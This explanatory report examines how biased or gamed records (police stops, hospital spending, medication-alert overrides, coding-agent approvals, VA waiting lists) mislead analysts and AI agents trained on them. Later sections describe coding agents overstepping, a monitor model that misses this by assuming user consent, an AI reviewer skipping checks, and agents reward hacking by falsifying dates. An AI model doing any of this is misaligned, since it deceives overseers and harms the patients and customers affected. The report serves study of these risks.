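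Cheng and colleagues call the lender's decision the "ground truth", though a loan officer may have approved it without reading closely. Before the reward stage, they had GPT-5 write example answers for the smaller model to copy. When GPT-5 disagreed with the lender, they asked it to diagnose its likely mistake and try again. If a lender had turned someone down out of prejudice, this step would have pushed GPT-5 to find a respectable reason for the refusal, and the smaller model would then have been trained to copy it.

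The researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data to comply with fair-lending law. That was sensible, but the application form at St George's didn't ask about race either. They tested how often the model was correct and how good its explanations were, but a model that had copied a prejudice could pass both tests. They also asked ordinary readers whether each decision seemed fair, but each reader saw only five applications, too few to notice a pattern.

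Other recent studies look for bias more directly, but in general-purpose models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open models two versions of real mortgage applications, one placed in a mostly White neighborhood and one in a minority neighborhood. When a model denied both, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for the minority version. This happened even with a model whose approvals barely differed between the two versions. The models' reasons also matched real lenders' reasons poorly, which suggests that the models had their own patterns rather than repeating the lenders'.

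Results for hiring are even harder to explain as simple copying. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent paired résumés with different names to 14 models. They found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations of models, and they link this to changes in the later stages of training between 2023 and 2024. A developer's adjustments can evidently outweigh whatever a model picked up from old text. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that such models learn from huge amounts of internet text, not from one company's hiring records.

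The recent evidence neither confirms nor refutes the St George's pattern for language models. The audits show that models can treat similar people differently, but they did not test models trained on an organization's own decisions. The main reason to expect such models to copy past decisions is that training rewards matching the recorded decision, whatever motivated it. An agent that looks up similar past applications before it decides could pick up the same preferences without being trained on them.

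A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a set of past decisions, add a penalty of known size for certain names, and train a model on the result. They could then use Collier's paired entries to measure how much of the penalty the model had learned, and to check whether removing the names from the data was enough to eliminate it.

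## Errors built into police and hospital data

The files at St George's covered every applicant, including those the school rejected. But records of police stops leave out the people an officer noticed and let pass, and hospital bills leave out the care a patient needed but never got. Two well-known American studies, neither involving AI agents, showed how gaps like these can mislead an analyst about race.

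### Force in recorded stops

Researchers often look for discrimination in policing by comparing how frequently officers use force on stopped people of different races, after adjusting for details such as the time and place. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) showed that this comparison misleads if race also affects whom officers stop.

In this invented example, officers encounter 200 people from group A and 200 from group B. Half of the encounters in each group are serious, such as an assault, and half are minor, such as jaywalking. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters, but in the minor ones they stop only people from group B.

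| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 200 | 200 |
| Serious encounters: stops, and uses of force | 100, 30 | 100, 30 |
| Minor encounters: stops, and uses of force | 0, 0 | 100, 10 |
| Force as a share of recorded stops | 30% | 20% |
| Force as a share of all encounters | 15% | 20% |

An analyst who has only the stop records would see force in 30% of group A's stops and 20% of group B's, and might conclude that officers treat group B more leniently. But across all encounters, group B faces force more often. The 100 minor stops add 10 uses of force that nobody in group A experienced, but they also lower group B's rate per stop because officers seldom use force on jaywalkers.

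Knox and colleagues derived a correction. It needs one extra number, ρ, which is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white:

effect of race on force in minority stops = (minority rate − white rate) + ρ × white rate

If group B is the minority in the example, ρ is 0.5 and the effect is −10 + 0.5 × 30, or +5 percentage points. Five percent of group B's 200 stops is 10, the number of uses of force in the minor stops. Researchers can't calculate ρ from stop records alone, because the records don't show what the officer would have done if the person had been white.

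The researchers applied this correction to data from a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, covering about 5 million stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2003 and 2013. Officers used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. The usual method implies that about 10% of those incidents, or about 75,000, would not have happened if the civilians had been white. The correction raises the estimate to 39%, or 307,000 incidents.

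They used 0.32 for ρ, calculated from an earlier study that compared New York stops with local arrests. Another study had found that stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8% of white suspects and 2.5% of Black suspects in similar situations, which implies that ρ is at least 0.34. The agreement is reassuring, but the 39% still depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were 0.16, the same formula would give roughly 24%. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) later reported in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had put 0.35 in place of 0.32 for Black civilians in one table, with only slight effects on the results.

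### What the correction assumes

The correction relies on four assumptions, and each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Whenever officers use force, a record of the encounter exists | Officers don't report a shove |
| Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass | Officers stop white visitors to a Black neighborhood because they suspect them of buying drugs |
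| Force is at least as likely in encounters that would lead to a stop whatever the person's race as in the extra minority stops | The officers who make the extra stops are unusually violent |
| After adjusting for recorded details, officers meet both groups in comparable circumstances | Officers carry heavier weapons on patrols in minority neighborhoods |

Knox and colleagues excluded all stops for suspected drug deals and got similar results, which makes the second assumption less worrying. They argue that the comparison of recorded stops would fail even if the fourth assumption were true, though they don't insist that it is.

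The third affects the direction of the error for some questions. Suppose officers in the example had used force in 50 of group B's minor stops instead of 10. The records would then show force in 40% of group B's stops and 30% of group A's. An analyst might conclude that officers treat group B more harshly after a stop, even if they would have been just as rough with any jaywalker they stopped. In that case the records would exaggerate discrimination after the stop but still miss the discrimination in the stop itself.

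### Objections and replies

The main published objection came from Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. They point out that an analyst may want to study only a later decision, such as whether a prosecutor presses charges after reading an arrested person's file. If the analyst can see everything in the file that influenced the prosecutor, comparing similar files about people of different races can measure discrimination in charging, even if officers discriminated when they made the arrests. They called the required condition "subset ignorability" and illustrated the approach with about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county.

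Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that the condition almost never holds for police use of force. The same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and factors that reports rarely record, such as the officer's suspicion or mood, influence both decisions. Stops of minority civilians may therefore include both assaults and jaywalking, while stops of white civilians are nearly all for assault. The condition would then hold only if officers used just as much force against jaywalkers as against people committing assault, or if other biases exactly cancelled the difference.

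Gaebler and colleagues accept that force is a hard case because one person makes both decisions, so the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, and they are partly answering different questions. Suppose the reports in the invented example noted whether each encounter was serious. An analyst could then compare the serious stops, find force in 30% for both groups, and correctly conclude that officers treated the groups alike in those stops. But the analyst would have no minor stops from group A to compare with group B's, and still wouldn't know that group B faces more force overall. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) similarly points out that studies that start from the stop leave out discrimination in the decision to stop someone.

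Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, found a way to drop the second and third assumptions by calculating a ratio instead of a difference:

true ratio = ratio in recorded stops × (odds that a stop involves group B ÷ odds that an encounter does)

In the example, the ratio in recorded stops is 20/30. Group B is stopped twice as often as group A, although police encounter the two groups equally often, so the true ratio is 20/30 × 2, or 1.33. This matches the 20% and 15% in the table. In New York, based on recorded stops alone, Black civilians appeared to have a 29% higher risk of force than white civilians. After the correction, their risk was about 14 to 32 times that of white civilians, depending on which outside survey was used in place of the missing encounter data.

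The wide range reflects how little is known about the encounters. The surveys cover residents or people who had contact with the police, and Zhao and colleagues call them "crude approximations" of whom officers see on the street. Knox and colleagues are skeptical of using population figures for this purpose because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The evidence that stop records understate the gap is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

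Better data could settle more of this than better statistics. Under their four assumptions, Knox and colleagues can calculate the effect of race across all encounters if they know only the total number of encounters with each group in each kind of circumstance. They suggest starting with traffic stops, since highway cameras already photograph passing cars. Researchers could take a random sample of those cars and use the license plates to see which ones the police stopped.

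### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Hospital data can mislead even when it covers every patient. Some American health systems use software to choose patients for care-management programs, which give extra help to people with complex medical needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example of this software that affected millions of patients. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy label for how ill the patient was.

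The researchers had both the algorithm's scores and the patients' health records, so they could check whether people with the same score were equally ill. Their sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program, and a score above the 55th led to a referral.

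Among the patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. An algorithm that predicts spending correctly will therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Suppose two patients each have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. The first sees specialists regularly and costs the health system $12,000 a year, while the second can't easily get time off work and costs $8,000. The algorithm could predict both amounts exactly and still rank the second patient as less in need of help.

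An audit that compared predicted with actual spending would have found little wrong. The researchers found the gap because they compared the scores with a measure other than spending. Spending was still an understandable choice of label, since every bill records it and health systems hope these programs will save money.

To estimate how many patients the label affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who got extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

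They also trained new algorithms on the same health system's data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total spending and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In a later test with the software's manufacturer, a label that combined health with spending reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%. The improvement came from changing the label, without collecting new records.

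Even the better label is a proxy, because a chronic condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances of a diagnosis. If that affects Black patients more, the real gap in illness may be larger than the one the researchers measured. They also looked for signs of poorly controlled disease, which is a useful second check, but those tests require an appointment too.

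### When records decide where to look

Organizations use old records to decide where to look for problems, and whatever they find there goes into the new records. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this loop in PredPol, a program that used past crime records to tell police where to patrol. They simulated using it to find drug crime in Oakland, California, and used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. The program kept sending officers back to the same places, and its predictions moved further and further from those estimates. The neighborhoods it picked were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

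To explain the loop, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of colored balls, in which each ball is a recorded crime in one of two areas. Every morning the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the area it stands for, and put it back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that color. The officer never misreports anything and finds crime at the true rate, so any error comes from the loop. The chance that the next new record comes from area B is

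n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n is the number of records an area already has and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit.

Suppose crime turns up on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. For patrols to match crime, B should get 52.4% of them. But if patrols are assigned in proportion to past records and B already has 60% of those records, it will get 62.3% of the new ones. If it has 90%, it will get 90.8%. Because B's share of new records is always above its existing share, its total share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run B gets all the patrols.

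But if each area starts with 50 records, the average path in this simple model would need more than a trillion records before B got 90% of the patrols. Over a realistic period, the starting records matter much more. If the two areas have equal crime but A starts with 80 records and B with 20, A's expected share stays at 80% however long the officer keeps patrolling. The loop can therefore cause harm by preserving past bias, even if it doesn't increase it.

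Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and the system discards old records, as PredPol did by using only recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving almost all of them.

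Calls from residents help because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, only slightly too many. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. The researchers doubt that, and people who distrust the police may well call less often.

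They also propose discarding a larger share of the records from places that get more attention, which requires no change to the prediction software. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds crime on 10% of the days in each. The log has 90 crimes from A and 10 from B. If each record from A has a 10% chance of being kept and each record from B has a 90% chance, about nine remain from each place, correctly showing equal crime. In the simulations, this brought the predictions back to roughly the right level, though they remained noisy. The fix can't recover any information about a place the officer never visits.

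### The same faults in a fraud log

An insurer's fraud log could have all of these faults. Its labels are selective because it records findings only for the claims staff choose to investigate. The following example is an inference from the police and hospital studies and uses invented numbers.

Suppose investigators at a northern branch open a file only when a claim looks serious, while those at a southern branch open one for every claim. With the same figures as in the police example, the northern branch rejects 30% of the claims it investigates and the southern branch rejects 20%. A manager comparing those rates might think the southern branch is more lenient, even though it rejects a larger share of all the claims it receives.

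An agent trained on this log could make the opposite mistake and harm northern customers. If the log doesn't record how serious each claim looked, the agent learns to reject 30% of northern claims. If the company then let it decide every claim, including the ones that northern investigators never opened, it would reject about 60 of 200 northern claims, where people had rejected 30.

Judging by the prosecutor example, the log would be more reliable if one team referred claims, another decided them, and the log held everything the second team saw. An analyst could then use it to check whether the second team treated similar files alike. The log still wouldn't show whether the first team had referred the right claims.

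Proxy labels are probably common in fraud work because insurers often can't prove that a customer lied. A developer might count a claim as fraudulent if the customer withdrew it after investigators asked questions. Some of those customers were caught lying, but others had lost a receipt or couldn't spare a day for an interview. An agent trained on that label might predict withdrawals very accurately and still flag honest people who give up easily. Following Obermeyer and colleagues, the insurer could test the label by having experienced investigators closely review a few hundred withdrawn claims.

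A feedback loop starts once the agent chooses which claims to investigate. Suppose 5% of claims at each branch are fraudulent, and in the first year investigators review 800 randomly chosen claims from the north branch and 200 from the south. They find 40 frauds in the north and 10 in the south. An agent that assigns next year's reviews in proportion to known fraud will again send 80% of them north, and the new findings will seem to confirm its choice. Developers who retrain a customer-support agent on its own replies can create a similar loop.

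Logging the reviews that found no fraud partly fixes this, because analysts can then divide the number of frauds by the total number of reviews, which gives 5% for both branches. But the comparison is fair only if investigators choose claims the same way at both branches. If the north branch reviews only its most suspicious claims, its rate will look high for that reason alone, and nobody could tell from the log.

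The insurer could avoid this by reviewing a small random sample of claims from every branch each month and recording each claim's chance of selection. Developers could then give more weight to findings from branches that are rarely reviewed, which has much the same effect as discarding records from branches that are reviewed often. Most of the random reviews would find nothing, and some honest customers would wait longer for their money.

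## Approvals given by habit in hospitals and coding tools

An approval log rarely shows whether anyone read the request, because the entry looks the same whether the approver studied it for ten minutes or clicked the button out of habit. By contrast, an insurer that has investigators review a random sample of claims knows that somebody read them.

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for more than twenty years, because their prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings they can usually dismiss with a click. Those studies don't involve AI agents, so any lessons for training them are inferences.

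### Medication alerts that doctors override

Hospital drug-ordering software checks each order against the patient's other drugs, known allergies and the usual doses, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. A doctor overrides the alert by placing the order anyway. In a 2006 review of 17 papers, reprinted in van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

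Override rates have hardly changed since. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The override rate there was 95%, and more than a third of the overrides had no recorded reason.

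Doctors are right to override many alerts. Two studies in the 2006 review found that more than a third of the alerts were false alarms. In one of them, doctors also overrode valid alerts, for instance because the patient had taken both drugs together before without trouble, and expert reviewers agreed with 95.6% of these overrides.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overridden alerts. In many of them, experts judged whether the doctors were right to override. The table gives the lowest and highest figures for each type of alert.

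| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that experts approved |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

An 80% override rate for drug interaction alerts could therefore mean that nearly all the overrides were sensible or that hardly any were. Differences between the experts' standards probably explain part of the spread.

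Doctors respond differently to better-targeted alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies break down the drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a recorded earlier prescription for such a painkiller, but only 4% of the others. Doctors who clicked without reading would not produce that difference, although it doesn't prove that the overrides were safe.

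There is no agreed way to tell from a log whether doctors have stopped paying attention to alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses compared with an earlier baseline, which requires someone to judge whether responses were appropriate.

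### What doctors did after the click

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared 496 overrides of software alerts with patients' charts at primary care practices near Boston and judged 68% of them appropriate. They took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the results don't describe the average clinician. The software had already dropped many of its least useful alerts.

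Clinicians had to choose a reason from a menu to override an alert, and they most often chose "will monitor as recommended". Among the appropriate overrides with that reason, charts showed that the clinician had ordered the monitoring in only 43 of 121 cases. A model trained on this log would learn to promise monitoring, and nothing in the log would show that clinicians usually didn't order it.

In 80 overrides, the clinician chose "other" and typed no explanation, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them. A developer who discarded every unexplained override would therefore lose many decisions that may have been sound.

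In a simulation, van der Sijs watched 18 hospital residents enter orders for six invented patients in a noisy room under time pressure, and interviewed them afterwards. The residents overrode 75% of the alerts. In about 30% of cases they chose the wrong action, gave a wrong reason, or both. Three residents did not notice one of the alerts. But every resident dealt correctly with a thousandfold overdose of a heart drug, so they were still using their judgment.

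The worst result was for an alert that doctors can usually override safely. The alert warns that captopril, a blood pressure drug, can cause a severe drop in pressure when a patient already takes a diuretic. It matters when the patient is just starting captopril, as in the test, and 15 of the 18 residents handled it wrongly. An agent trained on past overrides of this alert would probably make the same mistake, because overriding had nearly always been right.

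Accepting an alert isn't proof of good judgment either. Several residents followed an alert's advice on the maximum dose of an epilepsy drug, but the patient had nerve pain, for which that dose was too high.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents ask for approval in much the same way. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that many stopped paying close attention. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to refuse, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

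The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. In a more informative test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, and the software replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, and Anthropic was promoting a replacement for the prompts. Even so, such a low refusal rate is hard to explain if most testers were reading the prompts.

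The replacement, auto mode, has a second AI model check the agent's riskier actions and block those that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorize. It stopped 89% of the same planted commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the second model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action before. An agent trained on approval logs could easily make the same error.

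Independent research also suggests that people approve many actions without reading them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check actions carefully before approving them. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

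Some approvals in these logs may not reflect a person's decision about that particular action. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. A log that records only "allowed" would mix approvals a person gave at the time with those given automatically by a rule written earlier.

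### How much information an approval carries

In this invented example, a reviewer receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 should be refused. The reviewer reads a random 30% of them, refuses the 30 bad requests in that sample, and approves everything else. The 970 approvals, 97% of all requests, include the 70 bad requests the reviewer didn't read. So 7.2% of approvals are bad, compared with 10% of all requests.

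If b is the share of requests that are bad and r is the share that the reviewer reads, then

approval rate = 1 − br

bad share of approvals = b(1 − r) / (1 − br)

Very different reviewers can produce the same approval rate.

| Requests that are bad | Requests the reviewer reads | Approval rate | Approvals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 97% | 7.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 27.8% |

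In the main example, an approval is only weak evidence that a request is good. There were nine good requests for every bad one before the review, and there are about thirteen for every bad one among the approved requests. A refusal is much stronger evidence that a request is bad, because all 30 refused requests were bad.

An agent trained to imitate this reviewer learns to approve nearly everything, even if bad requests are easy to recognize. The reviewer approved 70 of the 100 bad requests, so training moves the model toward a 70% chance of approving a bad request. If the agent always takes the most likely action, it approves all 1,000 requests and still matches the log 97% of the time. Unlike the program at St George's, which copied a preference that the selectors had, this agent copies approvals that mostly involved no judgment.

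The log still has some use because the model would give bad requests a lower chance of approval than good ones. A developer could use that difference to send the most doubtful requests to a person. Knowing which 300 requests the reviewer had read would be better, because the agent could learn to refuse bad requests if it were trained on only those 270 correct approvals and 30 correct refusals.

### Fields that help, and how people could game them

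Many approval logs lack the details needed for that selection. Only 41 of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

The most useful extra detail to record is probably whether the reviewer opened the document, since nobody can read a file without opening it. A manager who never opened the file can still make a well-informed decision, for example after discussing the purchase by phone. The person who clicked may also not be the one who decided. *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues, 2011) followed 14 hospital teams and found that senior doctors strongly influenced what to prescribe but rarely used the ordering system themselves.

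Opening a request may not be enough to understand it, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show a command rather than its effects on the user's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so a user might read the whole prompt without learning what the command would do.

Keeping only the opened requests can also distort the training data. Suppose the reviewer looks at the titles first and opens the 300 most suspicious requests, which include 80 of the 100 bad ones. Refusals would then make up 27% of the training examples, although only 10% of all requests are bad, and a model trained on them might become too strict. Once managers know that the company counts openings, they can also open each file and close it without reading it.

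Review times can help show whether people read work before approving it, provided that the software measures time spent reading. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers think most of that was waiting, so a developer who treated it as time spent thinking would conclude that the reviewers had become more careful.

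Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation for the rising approvals, but they didn't measure code quality directly and couldn't rule out that the agents had improved. A reviewer who approved more often because the code was better would leave a similar log. Time spent on review is also easy to fake, since a manager can leave a request on the screen during lunch.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who accepted a medication alert later placed the same order again. The researchers therefore counted an alert as overridden if the identical prescription reappeared within 48 hours. A log of only the first click would have shown those doctors following the advice.

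The lack of a reversal proves much less, because a company may never notice an unnecessary purchase. Managers also have a reason to leave a bad approval in place if reversals count against them, or to correct it through a new request that the log doesn't link to the old one.

### Re-reviewing a random sample

A company can estimate how many approvals were wrong by having someone reread a random sample. In the invented example, it might draw 200 of the 970 approvals and find 14 bad ones, or 7%. The true share of bad approvals would then probably be between about 4% and 11%. That range rules out both the reviewer in the table who read everything and the one who read only a tenth.

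Showing that errors are rare takes more work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends about 3/q clean audits before anyone skips review, where q is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. If the true rate were q, the chance of finding no errors in n audits would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q. A company that tolerates errors in 1% of approvals would therefore need about 300 clean audits in a row.

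The second reader should not expect the approvals to be fine. In an experiment in the same paper, an AI reviewer checked drafts, 30% of which had errors. When the researchers told it that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review. The experiment used a single AI model, so it is mainly a warning to companies that plan to have AI do the second reading.

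The second reader also needs enough information to judge fairly. Slight and colleagues classed many overrides as inappropriate because the two drugs were dangerous together, before any detailed review of the patient's chart. They could have counted an override as inappropriate even when the clinician had a good reason for it in that particular patient.

A company could also plant bad requests, as Anthropic did, to measure how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers caught 30% of the planted requests and refused 3% of the real ones, the company could divide 3 by 30 to estimate that 10% of real requests are bad. This works only if the planted requests resemble real ones and reviewers never refuse a good request. The same calculation with Anthropic's figures would imply that 22% of commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe. Users surely also refuse commands that are merely unhelpful,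 and the testers may have been less attentive than ordinary users.

People can game these checks too. If the company always audits purchases above $5,000, managers will read those requests and approve the rest without reading them, so the company has to choose which decisions to audit at random, after they are made. Reviewers may learn to recognize planted requests and warn their colleagues. A manager judged only on bad approvals can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the second reader also needs to check a sample of refusals.

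## Waiting lists, targets and reward hacking

A manager who refuses every purchase to score well in an audit still leaves an accurate log, but schedulers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system in Phoenix changed the log itself. The VA wanted patients to get appointments within 14 days. Some schedulers later admitted that they had manipulated dates because of pressure to meet that goal, unlike clerks who tidy a file without meaning to deceive anyone.

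### How Phoenix shortened waits on paper

A recorded wait is the number of days between two dates, so moving the first date later shortens the recorded wait without getting the patient seen any sooner. For existing patients, the VA counted from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to come. For new patients, it counted from the day a scheduler created the appointment or put the name on the official electronic waiting list. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes how staff moved both starting dates.

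For existing patients, schedulers found the next open slot, asked whether the patient could make it, and entered that day as the desired date, so the recorded wait was zero. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 told the inspectors they based the desired date on the doctor's availability or the next open slot, and ten of those 30 had been taught to do so. That year, 66% of existing patients' primary care appointments were recorded as having no wait.

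Staff also rewrote appointments after booking them. Supervisors told schedulers to review a report of their appointments with waits over 14 days, and 11 of the 34 people familiar with this report said they had "fixed" entries or been told to. Some did this by booking a new appointment over the old one, for the same day and hour, with a later desired date. This removed the old appointment without recording a cancellation, according to an interim report three months earlier, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014).

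Staff delayed the start of the waiting-time count for new patients by printing out each request and keeping the paper in a desk for days or weeks before booking an appointment or adding the name to the official list. They then destroyed the printouts because these contained personal information, so the inspectors could not work out how long those patients had waited.

Suppose a veteran asks for a first appointment on March 1, a scheduler creates the appointment on May 31, and the doctor sees him on June 24. He has waited 115 days, but the record shows 24. In the inspectors' random sample of 226 new patients, the actual wait also averaged 115 days and the recorded wait averaged 24.

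| Phoenix primary care, financial year 2013 | Recorded or claimed | Inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 new patients | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share of those 226 who waited over 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August | 50% | 16% |
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the desired date, June to August | 86% | 59% |

These samples covered only completed appointments, so they left out everyone who was still waiting. The inspectors found more than 3,500 veterans who wanted appointments but weren't on the official list. However, at least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some VA care, for instance in the emergency department. The inspectors found 28 cases of clinically significant delay. Six of those patients had died, but the inspectors could not establish that delays caused the deaths.

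An audit trail should have shown who changed which date. But some of the audit controls in the Phoenix records system were switched off, which made it harder for the inspectors to tell whether anyone had maliciously altered the data. The VA turned the controls on at all its medical centers after the inspectors asked.

The figures also affected pay. The director claimed large improvements and received a raise and an $8,495 award, but the VA later took back both. Yet better work could make the figures worse. When the share of new patients seen within 14 days fell from 50% to 35%, a Phoenix doctor explained in an email that the clerks had become more efficient at taking people off the waiting list. They were presumably filling later slots that had been empty. An agent rewarded for that share would have received less reward for clearing the backlog.

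### English ambulances and the eight-minute limit

England's health service had a much broader system of targets. From 2001, the government gave each organization an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor results risked public shaming or dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported improvements with evidence from inspectors, auditors and patients.

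Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses declines unevenly as the minutes pass, but in other records it jumped at eight minutes and fell sharply just after. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

A jump like this is useful for screening a log, but it doesn't identify the false entries. If a smooth curve predicts 50 responses in the last few seconds before the limit and the log has 110, about 60 of those times are probably false, but the curve doesn't show which ones. The curve also doesn't show whether a service has changed which calls count toward the target. Services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and differences between patients probably can't explain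 so wide a range.

Some hospitals met their targets without falsifying their records. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, so some kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Every entry in the hospital's log of new appointments could have been accurate, so checking the dates might not have revealed the problem.

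The targets probably did some good too. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, while a patient survey showed 77%. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that part of the improvement was real. Bevan and Hood could not say how much, because nobody systematically audited the data. They point out that a target may be reported as met because work was good throughout, because it was good only where it was measured, because staff satisfied the target in ways that defeated its purpose, or because the figures were false. A developer who buys the records would face the same uncertainty.

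### Copying old gaming and discovering new gaming

Neither case involved AI agents, so applying these findings to agent training is an inference. An agent could copy gaming that is already in the log. If a log field serves as its reward, it could also find its own ways to game that field, even after training on a log that contains no gaming.

An agent trained to imitate the Phoenix schedulers would learn to enter the appointment date as the desired date. It might also learn not to offer slots more than a month away, since the doctor who explained the falling figures suspected that clerks were booking only about 30 days ahead. That practice would have depended on the printouts in the desk drawers, which the agent would never see. If the agent copied it, a patient who called when the next month was full would get no appointment.

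The second risk, reward hacking, doesn't require a bad example. If an agent earns a point whenever the recorded wait is 14 days or less, and it can edit the desired date, then entering a false date earns the point every time and is much easier than finding the patient an earlier slot. The recorded wait is a proxy label for the real one, and even if it was fairly accurate in the old log, it can stop being accurate once an agent is rewarded for changing it.

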